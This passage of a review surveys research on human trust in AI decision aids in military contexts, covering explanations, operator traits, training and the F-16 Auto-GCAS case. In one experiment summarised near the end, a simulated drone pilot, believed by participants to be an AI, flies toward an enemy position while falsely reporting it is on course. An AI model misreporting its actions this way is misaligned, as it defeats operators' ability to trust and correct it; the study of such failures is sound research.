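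Convenience also affected whether people checked the evidence. In earlier research that gave people links to outside sources, they followed at least one link only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. When the documents were one click away on the same screen, nearly two-thirds of participants opened both for every claim. Even then, people could take evidence as a sign of competence. With the source names removed, some participants judged a document by whether it contained statistics, which they could not check.

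### Experts with time to argue

Most of these experiments used people with no particular skill at the task. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in nine teams with the help of 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with a confidence score and an explanation for each, and then discussed what to submit. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have achieved only 77.6 per cent, so the teams contributed something of their own.

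The question of which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table shows how a checkable explanation works. An AI teammate answered carbon, with 93 per cent confidence, and its explanation used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer is element 7, nitrogen. A player could find the mistake in the explanation in seconds without knowing anything about how the AI worked, whereas the confidence score would only have misled them.

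However, explanations were seldom the main reason teams gave for changing an answer. An expert who watched the recordings attributed 54.8 per cent of these decisions to agreement between AI teammates, 35.0 per cent to the players' own knowledge and only 4.4 per cent to explanations. Agreement was useful in this game, unlike with the used cars, because different people had built the agents in different ways. But it could still mislead teams, who usually failed to adopt one AI teammate's correct answer when the other repeated their wrong one.

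Gor and colleagues also compared the explanations that accompanied correct answers with those that accompanied the answers players chose. Correct answers tended to come with coherent reasoning and a sound grasp of the question, whereas players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Only reference to specific evidence in the question was among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when explanations cited particular clues. In one round, a team dropped its own answer, which an AI teammate had endorsed with 95 per cent confidence, for a correct one that had 80 per cent confidence but a better citation.

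These are correlations. Agents that cite clues may be better in other ways, or may have cited them on easier questions. Developers could also train an agent to quote the question whether or not it understands it, and the quotations would then no longer be a good sign.

In another part of the game, teams could not use explanations because they had to decide in advance whether to let an AI teammate answer on its own or silence it for the rest of the match. They relied chiefly on its recent performance. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing agents, though 73 per cent of the decisions came later than ideal. Similarly, an operator deciding whether to let an identification aid label tracks automatically has to rely on the aid's record, because the explanation of each label arrives only after that decision.

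### Stated reasons and real ones

A reason can be true and easy to check but have little to do with why the system produced its output. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which also contains the fact-checking experiment, distinguishes whether an explanation seems sensible to people, whether it helps them reach their goal, and whether it is faithful to what the model computed. Suppose an aid labels an aircraft hostile mostly because of its unusual route, but the explanation mentions its descent. The operator confirms that the aircraft is descending and accepts the label without checking the route, which is unusual only because of a storm.

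*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) retells an example from Rudin that shows how convincing an uninformative explanation can be. Some image classifiers come with a heat map of the parts of a picture that counted towards a label. For a photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" highlighted sensible areas, but the map for "transverse flute" highlighted almost the same ones. A person who saw only the husky map would probably conclude that the software recognised dogs for good reasons.

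Afroogh and colleagues present this worry as a dilemma. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If the simpler model matched the original perfectly, the original would no longer need explaining. If it doesn't match perfectly, the explanation may be wrong in a given case. They would rather have qualified experts test a system's outputs against real outcomes than give users explanations that may be inaccurate.

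The dilemma rules out perfect explanations of this kind, but an operator may not need one. An operator can compare a statement that an aircraft is descending with the aircraft's altitude, however the software produced the statement, and if it is false, the operator has good reason for doubt. An approximation can also be useful if someone has measured how often it is wrong. The dilemma does show that developers have to test explanations as well as labels, just as they have to test confidence figures.

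### Wood's argument about soldiers

Wood, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, argues that explainability matters much less in combat than official policy suggests and may even make soldiers less careful. Many weapons do not need to be explainable. A missile that homes in on radar emissions, for example, follows simple rules, and its users need to know when it will work but not why. If a weapon selects targets unsupervised, nobody is there to read an explanation, and a list made beforehand of everything that might influence its choices would be too long to use.

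The remaining systems, such as the identification aid, are ones that a person can overrule. Wood sees problems with both short and full explanations for these systems. A short explanation may omit the factor that caused the error, while a full one takes time that a soldier under attack does not have and may require a computer scientist's training to follow.

Wood's more original claim is that explanations could lead an army to think people don't need long practice to learn a system's quirks. If every system explains its actions, commanders may come to believe that a soldier trained on one can safely operate another, or that any sensible person can supervise a system by reading its explanations critically. Explainability could then become a "check box" that permits deployment.

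Wood compares such systems to dogs. A handler cannot know what goes on in an assault dog's mind but can predict its behaviour very well after training with it. Wood claims to recognise six kinds of sniffing by a pet dog, including one that means it has found food and one that means it is only hoping to. A written guide would not help a stranger much, because a stranger told that the dog sniffs faster when food is near would not know how fast it normally sniffs.

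Wood warns that armies might cut training because a system is explainable, but does not present a case in which one did. Some of the experimental evidence fits the warning. Spillner and colleagues' novices, the people most like a soldier with little training on a system, followed well-explained advice almost regardless of its quality. But the experiments concern individuals at a screen, and Wood's claim is about institutions.

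The comparison with dogs also has limits. Unlike a dog, a system can change overnight, and a software update can make an operator's hard-won familiarity with it out of date. An operator may also supervise many systems, while a handler usually works with one dog. A stranger has difficulty using the guide because it refers to a baseline that only the handler knows. An operator can understand "The aircraft is descending" without such a baseline, because the altitude is on the screen. Wood's case is strongest against explanations that only a person familiar with the system could interpret.

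Wood does not want armies to give up explainable AI. Engineers can use explanations to find out why a system fails and correct it before deployment. Afroogh and colleagues, despite their criticisms, also accept that explanation tools help with debugging. For example, an engineer can compare the stated reasons for a thousand labels and notice that the software keeps mistaking a certain kind of cloud for an aircraft. Investigators can also use explanations to find the cause of a single misidentification, as long as the system recorded its reasons at the time and those reasons were faithful. An explanation that was plausible but not faithful could lead them to the wrong cause.

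Some users also have time to check an explanation. The fact-checkers had up to five minutes for each claim, and the quiz teams could discuss an explanation before answering. A planner choosing tomorrow's drone routes can look into a doubtful reason, and so can an air-defence operator watching a slow, distant track. When a missile is approaching, the same operator may have time to notice that the software has given a reason but not to check whether it is a good one.

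## What operators bring: knowledge, disposition and workload

Two operators given the same track, label and explanation, and the same few seconds to decide, can make different choices. One may have seen the aid fail last month, or have twice as many other tracks to watch. Better machines do not remove these differences, though they may change how much they matter.

### Three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the task, the surroundings and the person's state of mind. Learned trust comes from past experience with automation, including training.

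Disposition affects an operator's initial trust. In the model that treats trust as a running count of good and bad experience, suppose again that a failure counts four times as much as a success. A trusting newcomer who starts with counts of 8 good and 2 bad has a trust of 0.80, and a wary one who starts with 4 good and 6 bad has a trust of 0.40. After both have seen the same 20 labels, one of them wrong, their trust is 0.82 and 0.70. After 200 labels with ten errors, it is 0.83 and 0.81. In this model, disposition matters most when a system is new. It can matter for much longer if the wary operator turns the aid off and never sees the 200 labels.

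Workload affects how much attention an operator can spare. Someone watching six tracks can compare a label with the altitude reading, while a colleague watching forty may have to accept the label without checking it. This difference probably comes from the workload rather than the operators.

Learned trust depends on which part of a system's record an operator happened to see. A crew member who was on duty when the aid labelled an airliner hostile has a reason to check how it classifies airliners, but a colleague who has only heard that the aid works well has no such reason.

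Survey respondents differ widely in their disposition to trust automation, but the differences may depend on the question. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. In an earlier study of attitudes to robots, however, Americans were the most positive. Younger respondents to the AI survey also trusted AI more than older ones. If this difference is generational, trust will rise as today's recruits become commanders, but if people trust AI less as they age, commanders will continue to trust it less than their crews do.

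### What people know about AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They recruited about 1,000 adults from each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

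After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten timed rounds. In most of these, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still going on. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so advisers were wrong about half the time under either description.

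Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from a short quiz and questions about their familiarity with AI and experience using it. They estimate that people with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 per cent further up the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They think people who know nothing about AI tend to avoid it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

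The curve alone does not show why reliance is appropriate among people at the top of the scale but averse among those at the bottom, since people at the top switched less. A switching rate also mixes good changes with bad ones, so the results of the switches are better evidence. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. Someone who is right at first half the time and then switches at random would score 50 per cent. People with more AI background therefore seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, as they were in the experiment on predicting student dropouts.

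The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, and only 25 of the 9,016 got both quiz questions fully right.

Horowitz and Kahn measured general trust in AI by asking people to react to seven statements, such as that AI is "sinister" or "exciting". People with above-average trust switched substantially more often when the AI was described as having finished its testing, but this made little difference to people with below-average trust. An army that publishes a good test record may therefore persuade mainly the operators who already like AI.

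People's skill at the task mattered too. Those who got all five practice rounds wrong changed their answer in response to the AI more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. This fits Lee's finding that operators weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. Taking advice is also sensible for people who cannot tell the aircraft apart, since they have little to lose by it.

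These effects are real but small. One statistical model of the rounds with AI advice includes difficulty, practice scores, age, sex, education, country and the description of the AI. It explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in whether people switched. A low figure is normal because single yes-or-no choices are hard to predict, but an army could not use traits like these to identify recruits who will rely too much on a machine.

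### West Point cadets and the public

Few people in the nine-country sample would ever operate an air-defence system. Kahn and colleagues therefore gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. In some of the harder rounds, a hidden feature made that check impossible.

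| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Estimated rate of switching to wrong advice when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

The rates in the second row look low partly because they include the trials in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The third row covers only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

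Even the higher rates understate how often people gave in, because wrong advice contradicted them only when their first answer was right. In the practice rounds, cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers were equally accurate, cadets would have given in to about 11 per cent of the wrong advice that contradicted them, and the public to about 35 per cent. These figures are rough, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

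The rates for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. Only about half of the advice was correct, so the highest possible rate was about 50 per cent. A rate of 45 per cent would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. That is not believable, because even people who were guessing would have picked the right answer half the time, and so would have agreed with half of the correct advice before seeing it.

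The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it. A cadet who was right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. They still conclude that the two groups were similarly averse to algorithms and that aversion was more common than automation bias in both, but the figures do not establish either conclusion.

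The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they read about the adviser. Counting human and AI advisers together, cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had finished its testing and 4.6 per cent when it had not. For the public, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (Overall switching rates are higher in the paper's summary statistics, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, so the paper evidently counts switches in more than one way.) Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and responding to evidence of testing is part of calibration. But the cadets could learn nothing from the description here about whether the advice was right. Relying on such descriptions would serve them well if their army reported its tests honestly, but would mislead them if a manufacturer exaggerated.

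### Why the cadets did better

The cadets' training may not explain why their answers differed from the public's, because the two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more familiar. They were all at one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public. The cadets also volunteered, in return for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half of the 529 invited finished the survey.

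The difference in skill may matter most. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have no good reason to keep their answer when an adviser disagrees, so calling their switches "bias" is a little harsh. The adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

Knowledge of AI does not obviously explain the gap either. The cadets scored much higher than the public on AI background (0.41 against 0.25), and 14 per cent of them got both quiz questions right, compared with 0.3 per cent of the original nine-country sample. Yet once the analysis controlled for cadet status, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. General trust in AI did not predict it either, and the cadets' average trust was slightly higher than the public's. If the cadets' education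 protected them, it may have been by teaching them to check their answers and stand by them, which an AI quiz would not measure.

The experiment also measured only errors of commission, because people could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The cadets might be no better than anyone else at avoiding errors of omission. They also answered a survey that took about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake.

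### Temperament and rank

In *Analysis of Facial Expressions*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues (2020) looked for differences in temperament. Their 19 participants steered a simulated vehicle behind a lead vehicle, once by hand and four times with automation available. The automation controlled either speed alone or both speed and steering, and worked either well or badly. The researchers then used a statistical method to sort the participants into four groups by age, personality, response to uncertainty and initial reports of trust, stress and workload.

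Good automation raised trust on average and bad automation lowered it, but groups of participants reacted differently. Six outgoing, emotionally stable people trusted the good automation more and were not much put off by the bad automation. Another six, who tended to respond anxiously to uncertainty, lost more trust when the automation was bad, especially when it also controlled the steering. These six also felt more stress whenever they had automation, whereas a group of three felt less.

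If these groups exist more widely, one remedy will not suit everyone. The Army Research Laboratory's *Personality-based approach may be key to partnering with robots* (2020), a public summary of the study, suggests that people prone to overtrust may need prompts to take control when appropriate. Similar prompts could make matters worse for people already biased against automation.

But the researchers sorted only 19 people into groups of three to six, using about a dozen measures, so another sample could easily produce different groups. The results concern ratings and facial expressions, so they do not show which group took control at the right moments. Konaev and colleagues call the participants soldiers, while Neubauer and colleagues describe them only as people aged 18 to 65 with normal or corrected vision.

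Senior officers help decide which systems an army adopts and on what terms. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking them to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems used in a war against a powerful enemy. The descriptions differed at random in nine features, including the system's precision, how much humans controlled it, who regulated it and how many civilians died.

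On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust was 0.31 lower with the most civilian deaths than with the fewest, a difference nearly three times the effect of precision. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that AI was a big part of the future.

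Engineers can design for precision and human control, so the results are somewhat encouraging for them. But the ratings seem to reflect both whether officers believe the system works and whether they approve of how the army would use it. If an officer rates a system lower because nobody regulates it, that is not a misjudgment of its accuracy. The officers also never had to accept or reject a recommendation, and Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and anxiety of a real crisis.

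### Workload and time pressure

Konaev and colleagues report that people who are in an emergency or handling several tasks at once tend to overtrust a machine's recommendations, even when other signs contradict them. This fits the flight simulation experiments but not the prescribing experiment, so busier operators do not always rely more on the machine.

The nine-country experiment provides only limited evidence about time pressure. People switched to the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds changed both the time limit, which was either ten or seven seconds, and how much of the aircraft people could see. The harder rounds also always came second, when people may have been tired. And when a feature is hidden, it makes sense to listen to an adviser that might have seen it.

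Lack of time can reduce checking even if the operator's opinion of the aid never changes. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and reveals 80 per cent of errors. An operator who receives six labels a minute can check them all and catch 80 per cent of the aid's errors. At 24 labels a minute, the operator can check only a quarter of them and, choosing at random, will catch 20 per cent. A clearer display that halves the time for a check raises this to 40 per cent. To get back to 80 per cent, the designers would have to make checks four times as fast, or the commander would have to assign four operators.

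Automation can also add to the workload. Konaev and colleagues cite research on Army supply convoys in which unmanned vehicles follow a lead truck carrying soldiers. This would put an estimated 37 per cent fewer soldiers at risk, but those who remained would have to do more of the sensing and deciding. In the driving simulator, people's reported workload tended to fall with good automation and rise with bad, although the changes were small and statistically borderline. If that pattern is real, a failing system takes up operators' attention just when they need it to catch the failures.

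The main West Point comparison leaves out the harder rounds, so it does not show whether the cadets' advantage would persist under this kind of pressure. Cadets who check carefully when they have ten seconds and one aircraft might behave much like anyone else when there are forty tracks on the screen.

### What training about AI has been shown to change

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think that this and the cadets' training in high-stakes decisions probably made them less prone to automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets followed wrong advice less often, but the results do not show that their education made them more willing to accept good advice. An operator who learned only to resist the machine would follow wrong advice less often but would also reject more correct advice.

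Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that training sometimes reduces complacency, because people learn how reliable a system is, and sometimes increases overreliance, because familiarity makes them less cautious. In the count model, both effects could result from what operators see during training. An operator who starts with counts of 8 and 2 and sees 100 correct labels in an exercise ends with a trust of 0.98. If five of the 100 labels are wrong, the operator ends at 0.82. The amount of training is the same, but in the exercise without errors the operator learns to expect a machine that does not make mistakes.

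General lessons about AI may also do little to help an operator who needs to know that a particular aid confuses drones with birds. A machine learning course can explain why such errors happen, but not which ones to expect on a given shift. It also doesn't teach crews to speak up when a label looks wrong, which is a separate skill.

The academy could test its own explanation fairly easily. It could randomly assign cadets to take their AI classes this term or next, then give both groups the aircraft task between the two terms. The researchers could compare the groups on RAIR and RSR instead of on switching alone. They would also need some rounds in which the AI gave no information about an important aircraft, and some in which the cadets had too many other tasks.

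## Practice, feedback and the order of decisions

Operators learn much of what they know about an aid by using it, but only if they find out when it was wrong. The people who judged used-car prices with an AI's help never found out, so more practice would have taught them little about its mistakes. Operators benefit more from finding an error if they can also correct the aid. Suppose an aid mistakes a friendly tanker for a bomber each of the ten times it appears during a shift. An operator who catches 70 per cent of these errors but can't correct the aid will miss three on average. If the first correction stops the aid repeating the mistake, the average falls to about 0.4, because the operator usually catches the error on its first or second appearance.

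The aid depends on the operator's correction to label the tanker as friendly, and the operator needs the aid because they can't check every label. But mistaken corrections spread too, so an operator who wrongly labels a bomber as a tanker may hide that bomber for the rest of the shift.

### Responsivity and interdependence

In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee (not the Lee who ran the pasteurisation experiments) argue that giving people information about a machine will not be enough for human-AI teams to succeed in the long run, even if it calibrates people's trust. Well-informed people still face hard decisions in complex work, and too much information can tire them so much that they leave the work to the machine. Chiou and Lee therefore want machines to have "responsivity", the ability to anticipate what would be useful and provide it as the situation changes.

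They propose five criteria for a responsive identification aid. It would have the data and equipment for its task and report promptly when it lacked them. It would alert an operator who had missed an important signal, make clear which of them was doing what, and keep track of changes in its surroundings and its own capabilities. When the operator's immediate goals conflicted with the commander's, it would support the commander's.

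Chiou and Lee accept that the idea needs a measure that could prove it wrong, and they are developing one. Their search of earlier research found substantial support for each criterion, including links to trust, but this does not show that responsive machines lead to better decisions. A direct test would give two groups aids with the same display and error rate, but only one group's aid would adjust to the operator and the situation. If the idea is right, both groups should do about equally well on routine tracks, but the group with the responsive aid should do better when something unplanned happens, such as a sudden change of mission. If it does no better, responsivity adds nothing to reliability and transparency. The researchers would have to keep the error rates equal throughout, because an aid that learned from corrections would become more reliable, which alone could explain the result.

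Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw (2021), in *The Role of Interdependence in Trust*, start from how partners in a shared task depend on each other. Each needs to be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary. A good display can make a machine observable and largely predictable, but an operator can direct the machine only if it can accept instructions in the middle of a task.

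This account can also be tested. An experiment could show all operators the same plan and the same reasons for it, but let only half of them tell the software to drop a constraint that no longer matters. The rest could only accept or reject the plan. If the account is right, the first half should do better when they have information the software lacks. If they do no better, being able to observe and predict the software was enough.

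### How the F-16 decides to take control

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, is a rare case in which trust in a real military system can be followed over several years. The system, which pilots can switch off, takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, steers it clear and hands control back. It is meant for pilots who are disoriented, overloaded or unconscious from the force of a turn.

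Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) explain how the system works in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. It also models an emergency recovery, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system starts the recovery when waiting any longer would leave too little room, allowing for errors in the map, the sensors and the model.

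The designers had to decide how early the automatic recovery should begin. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up at that limit. The tests indicated that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 375 metres in that time. All the system's errors had to fit within this margin.

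The same tests showed why any useful warning would annoy pilots. An alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react consistently, so the warning has to come at least half a second before pilots think it necessary. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning at all. Niedober and colleagues conclude that only an automatic recovery could avoid nuisance activations, which are those that pilots consider needless.

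The designers therefore required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the mission, and only then to avoid collisions. They put collision avoidance last because the system can't save pilots who have switched it off. Suppose a pilot would otherwise hit the ground once in 50,000 flying hours, and the system takes control needlessly once in 500. Over 2,000 hours, the pilot can expect four needless takeovers and has about a 4 per cent chance of needing a real one, so most pilots would know the system only as a nuisance.

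### What test pilots thought of it

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also knew that its designers estimated it would have prevented up to 98 per cent of past crashes of this kind, and they recognised the recovery as the one they would have flown themselves. Two chevrons on the display moved together as the aircraft neared the point of recovery, which helped the pilots anticipate a takeover.

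In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues asked these pilots to plot their trust against the system's capability. The 11 who did so generally undertrusted it at first and moved close to calibrated trust as they gained experience. Nearly two-thirds of the pilots were comfortable with a system that did the whole job and then reported what it had done. Those with the least experience of Auto-GCAS accepted the least automation.

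Some influences on trust had little to do with flying the aircraft. Pilots said that respect for the engineers made them trust the system before they had tried it, and that they would more readily trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it. Rumours reduced trust. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that the system didn't work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed had it installed. Because these pilots had helped to test the system, they may have thought better of it than other pilots would.

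### Three years with operational pilots

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation on air safety, describes "fierce resistance" to Auto-GCAS among pilots despite its potential to save lives. Joseph Lyons, an Air Force psychologist, recalls in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots did not like the system at first. After the Air Force introduced it in 2014, researchers surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots in three rounds between 2015 and 2018. Lyons summarises the results in *Trust Research in AFRL* (2021), a presentation for the Air Force Research Laboratory.

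| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors made them uncertain about it, and some units flew with it switched off. By the second year, stories of pilots it had saved had spread through the community. Lyons calls the rescue of one student, which was recorded on video, the "tipping point".

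AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes what appears to be the same incident. The student fainted during a training manoeuvre, and the F-16 went into a 55-degree inverted dive, accelerating towards supersonic speed. The instructor shouted "Two–recover!" over the radio several times, but the student did not respond, and Auto-GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

Instructors also had pilots practise the manoeuvre with a related function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which flies a recovery when the pilot asks for one. Pilots could therefore feel what an automatic recovery was like without first coming close to a crash. By the third year, Auto-GCAS was part of the training curriculum. Some pilots had also used the pilot-activated recovery in operations by then, and this further raised their trust in the automatic one.

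### How far reliability and purpose explain the change

The simplest explanation is that the system worked and pilots found out. Lyons names performance as the main driver of trust in the second year, and the rescues were vivid evidence of it. Avoiding nuisance activations is also a form of reliability. Probably no amount of practice or publicity would have persuaded pilots to trust a system that kept taking control unnecessarily.

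Lyons found that the case for the system was already "very strong" in the first year, when trust was moderate at best, so a clear purpose does not explain why trust later rose. Improving reliability can't easily explain all of the rise either. In the second year, pilots grew concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation, and engineers had apparently not delivered a planned fix by the third year, when trust was very high. Lyons notes that pilots understood the problem, could predict it and could direct the system. These are close to the conditions Johnson and Bradshaw set out, although the surveys did not test whether they led pilots to tolerate the nuisance activations.

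Most pilots also had no direct experience of the system's reliability. Even in the third year, about two-thirds had never had it activate, so their trust must have come largely from videos, other pilots and practice with the manual version. A rescue would add only one success in the model that counts successes and failures, but it evidently counted for far more with these pilots.

The surveys can't separate these influences, because the rescues, the training and the pilots' knowledge all changed together. No squadron received the same system without the videos or the practice. Fewer pilots took part each year, and those who stayed may have liked the system more. Still, the case shows that users may only partly trust a useful, well-designed system in its early years.

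Very high trust may not be appropriate either. A pilot who trusts Auto-GCAS appropriately leaves it on but flies as if it were absent. Three of the 15 test pilots thought it would change how pilots fly, and one admitted to flying lower more comfortably because of it. Test pilots also disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default, because pilots could use them to judge how low they dared to fly. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that the chevrons might also change how operational pilots fly. By the third year, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at targets on the ground).

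This could be a sensible use of extra information or the start of overreliance. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to find out. Only some pilots would see the chevrons, and researchers would compare how low each group flew. Questionnaires can't answer the question, because pilots' stated trust may not match how they fly.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Auto-GCAS acts without waiting for the pilot's approval, so the pilot has no recommendation to judge. When a system does give a recommendation, designers can choose whether people give their own answer before or after seeing it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice. Some of the 199 participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance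 compared with showing the advice and an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

A later experiment suggests that deciding first may make people more likely to stick to their own judgment without helping them tell good advice from bad. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Deciding first did not make them take longer.

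Agreeing with the aid less often can help or harm, depending on how accurate the aid is. In the earlier aircraft example, an operator who sided with the aid in 80 per cent of disagreements got 88 labels out of 100 right in normal conditions and 64 during jamming. If deciding first lowers that rate to 60 per cent, regardless of who is right, the operator gets 86 right in normal conditions and 68 during jamming.

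Deciding first also doesn't guarantee that people will stay independent of the AI, and it offers little protection when they hold their first opinion weakly. Spillner and colleagues' participants all gave their own answers first, but novices who saw a written explanation still usually switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong.

### Training people and machines together

If shared practice matters, a team's performance should depend on how it learned to work with its machine, not only on how good the machine is. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) came close to testing this. Thirty teams, each with a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, used a simulated drone to photograph targets. The pilot was a researcher following a script, but the other two believed it was a computer program.

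Ten teams learned only the basics. Another ten received "calibration training", in which they heard that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, saw it respond slowly, and learned to keep trying when it did not understand them. The last ten received "coordination training", in which they were encouraged to share essential information. The pilot set an example, but only during a practice mission, by sending or requesting this information after 20 seconds instead of 60.

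The teams then flew five missions, during which the researchers staged failures. Sometimes the equipment failed, for example when the photographer lost the flight data. At other times the pilot failed, either by repeatedly asking for information it already had or, in a simulated hijacking, by flying towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

Teams with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures and photographed targets more efficiently than teams with basic training. They also volunteered more information for every request they made. They were no better at dealing with equipment failures, where Johnson and colleagues had expected the benefit. Teams with calibration training did not overcome more failures than teams with basic training. When asked a single question after the last mission, they reported more trust in the pilot than the other teams did,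 but answers to a longer questionnaire did not differ significantly.

The pilot followed the same script for every team in the five missions, so a more reliable machine can't explain the better results. This is good evidence that practice with a partner can improve how people handle that partner's errors. It is less clear whether the pilot's example or the written encouragement caused the improvement, and each group had only ten teams. The result is also a reason not to judge training by trust ratings, because the training that best preserved trust was not the one that improved performance.

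Feedback about each machine's performance can have side effects. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people supervised four drones that identified targets automatically. For some participants, one drone was right 70 per cent of the time and the other three were always right. Those told each drone's accuracy performed better than those who were not, and checked the faulty drone more than the others. But their distrust also spread to the three perfect drones, which they checked more than people whose drones were all perfect did. Participants checked best when they received both feedback and training on realistic scenarios.

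Experienced operators may be more likely to judge each machine separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that fighter pilots did not let one unreliable drone lower their trust in the others. Lee's operators also did not let one unreliable controller lower their trust in the others. Lyons, who worked on the fighter pilot study, cautions that it needs replication.

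### Repairing trust after an error

De Visser and colleagues distinguish between lowering people's expectations when they trust a machine too much and repairing trust when they trust it too little. Repair is appropriate only if trust has fallen below what the machine's reliability warrants. Suppose one error cuts an operator's trust in an aid from 0.80 to 0.57. If the aid is still right 95 per cent of the time, the operator may need reassurance. If jamming has reduced its accuracy to 60 per cent, the operator's trust is about right and reassurance would do harm.

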